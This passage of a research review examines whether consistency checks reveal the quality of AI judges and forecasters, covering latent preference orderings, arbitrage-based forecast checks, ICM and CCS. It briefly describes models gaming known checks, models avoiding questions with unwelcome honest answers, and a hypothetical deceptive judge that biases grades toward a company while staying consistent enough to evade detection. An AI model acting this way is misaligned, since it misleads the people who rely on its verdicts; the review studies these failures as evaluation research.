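Contradictory choices need not be random. A judge might sometimes rank people by vulnerability and at other times by social status. Each ranking could be transitive, but answers drawn from both could still form a cycle, just as majority votes can even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

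Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items on each of four tasks. In two tasks about taste or value, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. In two factual tasks, they judged which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

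They extended the Bradley-Terry model by giving it several sets of strengths. The model first picks ordering k with probability πₖ, then compares the items' strengths in that ordering. It also has a probability αₖ of guessing at random. The overall probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ[αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) Pₖ]

where Pₖ is the Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j, given the strengths in ordering k. When Chawla and colleagues predicted choices on pairs they had left out of the fitting, several orderings generally did as well as one or better. The largest gains were on the runaway-car dilemmas and half-lives.

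They applied the same method to people's answers to the dilemmas. An ordering that protected children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the comparisons, and one that protected doctors, executives and other high-status people accounted for 26%. Gemma 4 31B used a single ordering similar to the more common human one. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices spread across nearly five orderings, the maximum the researchers allowed, but the exact number is doubtful because the method was less reliable with that many orderings.

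A single ranking could hide such a division. For a judge of value questions, it may be more informative to report that 59% of its verdicts follow one set of priorities and 26% follow another. But several orderings don't prove that there are several reasonable points of view, because the models also produced several orderings on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranked Denver third among the 50 cities by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its most common one.

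Chawla and colleagues also claim that no single ordering with random errors can explain the contradictions. Their proof assumes that errors follow the same distribution for every item. Mazeika and colleagues' method allows some outcomes to have much more variable utilities than others, so it can explain some of the same patterns with one ordering, but it cannot explain a true cycle. GPT-OSS 20B produced such a cycle on the dilemmas when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

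The success of several orderings is compatible with Wasson and colleagues' finding that only 13 of 60 sets fit a mixture of rankings, because the two studies set different standards. Wasson and colleagues asked whether a mixture could reproduce the probabilities exactly, while Chawla and colleagues asked whether it predicted choices better than a single ordering, and allowed for random guesses. A mixture can predict better than a single ordering without fitting the probabilities exactly.

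### Do stated preferences affect behaviour?

All these tests compare choices with other choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model's preferences affect anything else it does. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

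The researchers then had the same models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model either strongly preferred or ranked low. Three AI judges compared the texts without knowing which outcome the sponsor had promised.

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the texts. Texts written for those outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have written better texts, since directly urging them to make an effort improved the texts in 25 of the 28. Promising to fund something harmful made the texts worse.

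This gap between stated preferences and behaviour matters less for a judge than for a model whose goals are under investigation. A judge doesn't need to want the better essay to win, and ideally it would mark equally well whichever outcome it favoured. The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fictional. But the experiment shows that a coherent set of stated preferences can predict a model's other choices very well and still reveal little about its behaviour on a different task.

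Wang and colleagues tied choice more closely to behaviour by making models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, enough to reduce its chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal alternative from 50% to about 14%. Choosing a task is different from judging a text, so to test whether a judge marks political essays fairly, a tester should have it mark matched essays from opposing sides as well as asking which policies it prefers.

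## Are more consistent judges more accurate?

Forecasters are judges whose verdicts are probabilities, and unlike verdicts on essays or moral dilemmas, researchers can eventually check these against what happened. They can therefore measure forecasters' consistency now and see later whether the more consistent ones were also more accurate. This matters in practice because forecasting systems built on language models now compete with human experts, according to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026).

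### Four checks on forecasts

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long out of date, on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted violations that scored above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | Requirement | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
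| Paraphrase | Different wordings of a question get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of a quantity that can only rise (or only fall) do so from year to year | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

One negation pair consisted of whether more than half of US senators would be women in 2035, and whether half or fewer would be. One monotonicity question covered the men's 100-metre world record in five different years. The record can only get faster, so the forecast for 2036 must not be slower than the one for 2032. Bayes' rule, P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A), holds because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen.

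The Bayes figures look worse partly because of how the researchers scored them. For negation, a score of 0.2 means the two probabilities add up to 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of 0.04 scores 0.2. The scoring doesn't explain why GPT-4 improved so little on the Bayes check when it cut strong violations by more than half on the other three.

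Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times and found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

### Inconsistency as guaranteed profit

Measuring contradictions in percentage points can hide how much they matter. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, while another gives 89% and 1%. Both totals are 10 points away from 100%. But the second forecaster has put the chance that the event doesn't happen at both 11% and 1%, a far more serious disagreement for anyone buying insurance against that outcome.

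*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) measures contradictions by the money a trader could make from them. Each forecast is treated as a price in a betting market, which the trader can move. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. When the forecasts are consistent, every trade risks a loss. When they contradict one another, the trader can pick new prices that make a profit whatever happens. The arbitrage metric, V, is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

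For an event with probability p and an opposite with probability q, the metric is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If q equals 1 − p, the expression in brackets is 1 and V is 0. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The expression is then √0.24 + √0.24, or about 0.98, so V is about 0.04. The trader earns this by moving both prices to 50%, losing 0.18 on the outcome that occurs and gaining 0.22 on the one that doesn't.

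Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing if V is at least 0.01, roughly the value for forecasts of 50% and 60%. The forecasts of 89% and 1% give a V of about 0.06.

The researchers also used a second, "frequentist" measure. It compares each contradiction with the random error expected from a consistent forecaster who estimated every probability from 400 simulations of the world. Both measures put the results of different checks on one scale, so a tester can average them.

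The ten checks included negation, paraphrase and several rules about combinations of events. One, the conditional check, requires that P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). For example, a forecaster who gives a team a 50% chance of reaching a final and a 60% chance of winning it once there should give the team a 30% chance of the title. A forecaster who put the title at 40% instead would narrowly fail, with a V of 0.011.

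### Did the consistent forecasters do better?

To measure accuracy, Paleka and colleagues used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and wrote another 1,000 from news articles. All the outcomes became known in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They tested eight models as forecasters, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and ran some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In this table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with more violations had worse Brier scores.

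| Check | Websites, arbitrage | Websites, frequentist | News, arbitrage | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Conditional, with three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The combined results support a link between consistency and accuracy, but its strength varies widely between checks. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The 0.92 correlation is the highest of 40, so luck probably inflated it, but the conditional check's correlation never fell below 0.69.

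Some consistency checks are more informative than others. A check is unlikely to reveal much about a forecaster's knowledge if a forecaster can pass it by answering 50% to every question. That strategy passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, and paraphrase, because the answer never changes. It fails the two conditional checks in the table, because 50% × 50% is 25%, and one other check that requires probabilities to add up across events.

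These correlations come from only 14 forecasters for the website questions and 12 for the news questions. With 12 forecasters, an observed correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value from slightly below zero to above 0.8. Several forecasters were the same model with different instructions, so the effective number is even smaller.

Consistency and accuracy may also be correlated because better models have more of both, without either quality causing the other. Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with a general measure of ability, the error rate on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU. The error rate's correlation with the Brier score was 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency measures correlated more strongly with the Brier score in all four comparisons, which suggests that they measure something besides general ability.

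That evidence is fairly weak, because the difference between 0.55 and 0.62 means little with 14 forecasters, and the MMLU scores were only the closest match available for the forecasters. A better test would check whether, among forecasters of equal general ability, the more consistent ones are still more accurate.

The Brier score also reflects more than forecasting skill. A model with more recent training data has an advantage on recent events, however well it reasons. The mix of questions also affects the score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an invented example in which half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125. Another, who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the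 coin flips, averages about 0.1 and looks better, since lower scores are better.

The link may not hold on other tasks. Earlier work that Paleka and colleagues cite found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions.

Training for accuracy can improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on about 52,000 questions that they generated from news articles. They rewarded it for naming the right outcome and for giving that outcome a suitable probability. They did not reward consistency, but the trained model did much better on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks for long-term forecasts. This helps explain why accuracy and consistency go together, but it doesn't show that training for consistency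 improves accuracy.

### Does making a forecaster consistent make it right?

Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by changing its instructions. When they told it to write down the opposite of each question and then answer both together, strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But strong violations of paraphrase rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to about five groups of questions, so both could be chance, but there was no sign that the improvement on negation had spread to other checks. Another instruction, to convert every question into a standard wording, didn't reduce violations of paraphrase, which it was meant to fix.

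Paleka and colleagues used a more principled method. The prices that guarantee the trader the most profit are a consistent set of forecasts, so a forecaster could adopt them. Their ArbitrageForecaster prompts a model with a question and one or more related ones, calculates the trader's prices, and outputs the new price for the original question. If the model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, ArbitrageForecaster outputs 50% for the event.

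The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent, because ArbitrageForecaster corrects each question using its own set of related questions. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster then gives about 55% for the original and about 65% for the first paraphrase. Applying the method repeatedly shrinks such gaps. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on the news questions before correction and after four rounds.

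| Check used for the correction | Average V on that check | Average V on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

(The expected evidence check requires the probability of A to equal the average of its probabilities with and without B, weighted by how likely B is.)

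Each correction reduced violations of the check it targeted. Correcting for negation cut negation violations by almost 90%, but it more than doubled violations of the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131, and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for paraphrase or expected evidence improved accuracy somewhat. Overall, the researchers found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on other checks.

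The mathematics of the metric helps explain this. The trader's profit is the amount by which the corrected forecasts beat the originals on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Because the trader profits whatever happens, the corrected forecasts are certain to have a better total score than the originals. But the guarantee covers only the total, so a correction can improve a bad forecast while making a good one worse.

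Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 80% and its opposite 60%, and the event happens. ArbitrageForecaster changes these to about 62% and 38%. The Brier score for the opposite improves from 0.36 to 0.14, but the score for the event worsens from 0.04 to 0.14. Someone who asked only about the event would have received a more accurate forecast from the original, inconsistent model.

Negated questions may well have lowered accuracy here. A consistent forecaster would get the same Brier score on a set of questions as on their opposites. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on their original questions and a worse 0.176 on the opposites. If GPT-4o-mini had the same weakness, correcting for negation would have mixed its better forecasts with its worse ones.

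### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with an election forecast. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both forecasts to 45%. If the right figures are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it less accurate.

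The reasoning behind the two forecasts might show which one deserves more trust. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast the answers to 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. It also answered related questions, such as the opposite of each question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must occur, and a series of increasingly broad versions. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read each group of related forecasts with GPT-5.1's reasoning and revised the forecasts.

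They had trained this smaller model on earlier questions with three aims of roughly equal weight: a low Brier score, few contradictions, and forecasts close to the originals. The Brier score on the new questions fell from 0.152 to 0.138. They removed parts of the method and compared it with simpler methods to find out what had caused the improvement.

| Method | Brier score | Violations where probabilities should add up to 1 | Violations where one event implies another |
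|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Full method, not trained for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Full method, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts on the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |

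Training for consistency made the forecasts much more consistent but not measurably more accurate. Removing the reasoning barely reduced consistency but eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. Both methods that removed every contradiction were significantly less accurate than the full method, and GPT-5.1's forecasts were less accurate after it tried to reconcile them.

Even the related questions may not have mattered much for accuracy. In another version, the smaller model read ten separate attempts at the same question instead, and the Brier score still fell by 8.9%. Averaging ten forecasts without any training came close to the full method, and the difference could be due to chance. The gain seems to have come mainly from giving a model more evidence.

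Consistency is still useful apart from accuracy, because someone who must act on several related forecasts needs them to agree. Yuan and colleagues showed that a forecaster can be made much more consistent without becoming less accurate.

### Over-fitting to known checks

Developers who know which checks a tester will run can train a model to pass them. Paleka and colleagues warn that consistency could then be subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. A model could, for instance, learn to answer close to 50% every time.

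One protection is to test a model on kinds of check that were not used in its training. Such tests revealed ArbitrageForecaster's trouble with conditional questions. Yuan and colleagues tested on new questions but used the same three kinds of relation as in training, so their results don't show whether other contradictions became rarer. The same doubt applies to the judge that Liao and colleagues trained on sets of rules. Paleka and colleagues suggest going further and having a second model generate checks that it predicts the forecaster will fail.

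New kinds of check also make over-fitting harder. *Martingale Score* (2025) looks at how a model's belief changes while it reasons. A rational forecaster can't predict the direction in which new considerations will move it, because it would already have moved. The score is the slope M in a regression of the change in belief on the starting belief:

(belief after − belief before) = M × (belief before) + constant + error

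Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80% to three questions, then moves to 10%, 50% and 90% after reasoning. M is then one third, which suggests that reasoning tends to strengthen the model's existing beliefs. A tester can calculate M without knowing any outcomes. But this check is also easy to pass, because a model that never changes its probabilities gets a perfect score of zero.

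### Training on labels that fit together

Forecasting methods such as ArbitrageForecaster repair a handful of answers at a time. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for a whole set of answers that fit together and then trains a model on them. ICM is closer to the ordinary work of an AI judge because its answers are verdicts such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B".

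ICM starts with a pretrained language model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and a collection D of items without labels. It searches for the labels that maximise

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

I(D) is the number of logical contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. P(D) is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each item, ICM shows the model the other labelled items and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that item's label, then adds up these logarithms to get P(D). The constant α is the weight on predictability relative to contradictions, which the researchers initially set to 50.

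An example from the paper shows why both parts matter. It uses two pairs of opposite claims, one about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other about whether cheating on a software test or writing correct code is more harmless. Logic requires only that exactly one claim in each pair be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Mutual predictability favours the set that approves of honesty and correct code, because the model treats the two as examples of the same idea and they are more natural to it than their opposites.

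Trying every set of labels is impossible, so ICM builds one up gradually. It begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the model's most likely label, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the result if U rises. To avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice, it sometimes keeps the result even if U falls, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on these labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or answer keys. They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an older method that looks inside a model for a signal that takes opposite values on contradictory statements.

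| Task | ICM | Correct or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

For helpfulness, ICM is compared with labels from individual people, and a verdict counts as correct if it matches the majority of four other people. The other comparisons are with the correct answers. ICM came within about a point of the results from those answers without using any of them.

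The researchers also used the method to train a judge for a commercial model. They had the judge label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another AI judge gave these scores, however, so they measure agreement with that judge rather than with an independent standard.

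These are the best results so far for the idea that making verdicts fit together can make them right. But logical consistency seems to account for little of this success. When Wen and colleagues removed it from the objective, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. It was essential on the helpfulness task, where without it the search nearly always gave every item the same label, which is perfectly predictable but worthless. Logical consistency mainly ruled out such empty solutions, and the researchers consider mutual predictability more important. CCS, which depends much more heavily on logical consistency, did far worse on all three tasks where they tried it.

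Labels can be consistent and still often be wrong. Five people guessed which blog post a man had written, and their labels contained no contradictions, but they were right 60% of the time on the test posts, compared with 80% for ICM.

Mutual predictability works only if the model already has the relevant idea. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun". They arbitrarily declared that poem the better one, then asked Llama 70B to choose the better poem without telling it the rule. ICM did no better than guessing. The model had no reason to connect a poem's quality with the sun, though there was nothing illogical about the rule.

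*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory that fits this failure, in which ICM, debate between models and similar methods are ways of finding the answers that are jointly most likely according to the pretrained model. On this account, training gives the model a starting assumption about which patterns of answers are plausible, and the search for coherence brings individual answers into line with it. Answers improve where that assumption is good, but a reader with unusual taste would get verdicts that reflect conventional taste more consistently.

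### When another pattern is stronger than the truth

A model may also represent the right concept but represent another more prominently. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that need no correct labels, including CCS. They replaced ICM with a similarly accurate method that takes less compute, in which a model labels some examples and then repeatedly relabels them while it is shown its previous labels.

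In one test, each maths problem came with a note saying that some character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another test, the methods judged whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Such labels can be very consistent with each other, because political leaning, like truth, is a single property that runs through the whole set.

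Canavan and colleagues then mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which they regarded as having no definite answer. Ideally, a method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. They measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the maths, and 50% would mean that both kinds of claim contributed equally. Every method that worked without correct labels for these claims stayed below 60%, including some that were good at the maths, so these methods scored the contested political claims with about as much confidence as the maths. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture was artificial.

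## Can a judge pass every check and still be wrong?

An AI judge could pass several consistency checks without reading the essays it grades. If it marks every essay "good" and calls every comparison a tie, its verdicts stay the same when someone repeats the question, rewords it, pads an essay or swaps the order of two essays. Its comparisons also never form a cycle.

A test of sensitivity exposes this judge, because the verdict should change when something relevant changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* measures invariance and sensitivity together. Let J be the judge, x an item and Tx the same item after an edit. Then

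S = P(J(Tx) = J(x)) for edits that leave the correct verdict the same

R = P(J(Tx) ≠ J(x)) for edits that change the correct verdict

A perfect judge has S = 1 and R = 1. The judge that marks everything "good" has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

A high S guarantees nothing about R. Every edit either changes the correct verdict or leaves it the same, so S and R depend on separate sets of edits. We can therefore define a judge that keeps its verdict with any probability s after an irrelevant edit and changes it with any probability r after a relevant one. This judge is artificial because it has to distinguish the two kinds of edit. S and R might still be linked in real judges, but only measurement can show whether they are.

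Averaging S and R doesn't help, because a judge that marks everything "good" averages 0.5, and so does one that tosses a coin between "good" and "bad". Any judge that changes its verdict equally often after relevant and irrelevant edits has S + R = 1, so a useful judge needs S + R well above 1.

### Missing two-thirds of the changes

The researchers asked seven judges, mostly small models, whether scientific claims in four domains went further than the evidence. Suppose a study found that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin. Some edits widened the scope of such a claim, for instance from one basin to all basins. Others strengthened it, such as by deleting "may". Irrelevant edits changed the format, formality or clause order.

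The researchers turned each judge's grades into verdicts with a cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or more. Otherwise, a judge could have raised its R by changing its verdict more readily.

| Judge | S | R | Same grade when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 96% |
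| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 97% |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | – |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of irrelevant edits and 32% of relevant ones. They were responding to meaning, but they missed about two-thirds of the relevant edits.

Choosing a judge for its stability would have been a mistake, because the two judges with the highest S had the lowest R. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge but the least likely to repeat a grade exactly. Its verdicts varied less than its grades, presumably because small changes in a grade seldom moved it across the cut-off.

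The judges detected 38% of the edits that widened a claim and 26% of those that strengthened it. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time. If a judge like this supplied the reward for a model that writes scientific summaries, the model could learn to drop its hedges with little penalty. But the experiment covers only one criterion, and judges may be more sensitive to changes in an essay's argument or the facts of a legal case.

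### Who decides which changes matter?

People decided which edits ought to change the verdict. Three annotators independently labelled 478 pairs of sentences, saying whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. They didn't know which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators gave the intended answer, which left 246 of the 288 relevant edits and 96 of the 190 irrelevant ones. They also dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time.

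That rule eliminated both types of edit meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim. The model that wrote these edits had used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. After the researchers filtered out these phrases, one annotator still thought the padding changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never did. Padding is a standard test for verbosity bias, so people can disagree even about a change that most testers treat as irrelevant.

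Sensitivity tests therefore rely on some of the human judgment that consistency checks were meant to avoid. The annotators had to say whether an edit changed the correct verdict on a claim, though not what that verdict was. Judging the edit is often easier. For example, a reader can see that "all basins" claims more than "one basin" without knowing anything about rivers. But when a judge outperforms people, they may not know which changes matter. Moving one pawn can turn a drawn chess position into a lost one, and a tester may be unable to tell. Testers can use only changes whose effect they recognise, so they may miss a judge's subtler failures.

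Agreement with human verdicts doesn't fully establish that a judge is right either. A program that looked only at surface features such as length and punctuation reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer would be right 59.7% of the time. Human ratings can also measure different things under the same name. Chehbouni and colleagues found that three papers using the same collection of rated summaries handled "fluency" in three ways, and one gave the judge no definition.

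A judge can score perfectly on S and R and still be wrong every time. Suppose a judge says "yes" whenever the correct verdict is "no", and "no" whenever it is "yes". Its verdict changes exactly when the correct verdict changes, so S = 1 and R = 1. This judge would fail a test that also specifies the direction of the change, such as the rule that a worse criminal record must never help a suspect get bail.

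### Searching for truth inside a model

The hope behind Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method that did worse than ICM in Wen and colleagues' comparison, was that a consistency requirement could be so demanding that only the truth satisfies it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes even if its internal activity contains information about what is true. They looked for that information without using any correct answers.

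CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The model reads both versions, and CCS records its internal activity for each. A simple formula called a probe turns each record into a probability that the answer given is true. If p⁺ is the probability for "yes" and p⁻ the probability for "no", CCS adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

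[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 50% to everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give a total of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 50%.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put wrong answers before each question to mislead the model UnifiedQA. The accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

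However, CCS has the same limitation as S and R. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the formula's value unchanged, so the method separates answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, although they also describe a way to identify the true group without labels in principle.

### Arbitrary features pass too

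There is a deeper problem, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy CCS's requirement perfectly. Take the property of containing the letter "e". Let h be 1 if a question contains it and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms become

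[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

A perfect detector of the letter "e" scores zero, the lowest possible score, so it satisfies the requirement at least as well as a perfect detector of truth.

The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that CCS will find one in practice. To test that, the researchers ran film reviews through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and used CCS and two simpler methods to sort them into positive and negative. They randomly added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance level. In many of its 50 runs, CCS perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

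Opinions could mislead the methods too. When each prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, the methods tracked her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice in the prompt. A subtler version, which had no such word to match, showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer, even though CCS did well on other subjects.

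The consistency requirement may not have been responsible for CCS's successes. A standard statistical method made similar predictions without it, by finding the direction in which the model's activity varies most.

Adding more rules of logic might exclude irrelevant features, such as the words "banana" and "shed", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would isolate the truth. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and superstitious people helps a model predict internet text. These beliefs can be consistent but false, so a search for consistent beliefs may find an astrologer's, for example, instead of the truth.

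ICM's much better results two years later show that searching for coherence can work, but it depends on what the pretrained model has already learned, which is why *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* calls the whole process semi-supervised.

A deliberately misleading judge could exploit the same weakness. To promote essays that defend a certain company, for example, it could grade every essay as a sincere admirer of the company would. An admirer can have consistent opinions, so the judge's verdicts could stay the same under rewording, rank the essays without contradiction and respond to changes in the argument. If the judge was honest about every other subject, even comparing its verdicts with known answers would not reveal the deception unless some of the questions concerned the company.

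### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers have asked a more general version of this question, which is whether beliefs that fit together are more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in *What Price Coherence?* (1994) that they need not be. In their example, a detective has several witnesses who saw a man called Dunnit commit a murder, and another who saw him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the last witness mistook for him. The detective's beliefs now fit together better. But adding a claim to a list can never make it more likely that everything on the list is true:

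P(A and B and C) ≤ P(A and B)

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), treated each belief as a report from a witness. They showed that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and partly reliable. Their results don't depend on comparing a longer list with a shorter one, which might seem unfair.

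Agreement can still be powerful evidence, but only if the witnesses have some credibility to begin with and have not simply copied one another. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and two witnesses name the same one:

| Witnesses | Chance that the suspect they named is guilty |
|---|---|
| Independent, and each is right half the time | 90% |
| Independent, but both are guessing | 10% |
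| One is right half the time, and the other copies the first | 50% |

For the first row, we assume a mistaken witness picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. Both witnesses name the culprit 25% of the time. They name the same innocent person 9 × (0.5/9)² of the time, or about 2.8%. If the witnesses agree, the chance that the suspect they name is guilty is therefore 25/27.8, or 90%.

Two verdicts from one AI judge are not independent, because any bias in the model can affect both. A panel of judges from different companies may be a better check, but only if the judges tend to make different mistakes.

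### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent such a panel is. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct verdict was the most common answer among 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then k judges are worth about

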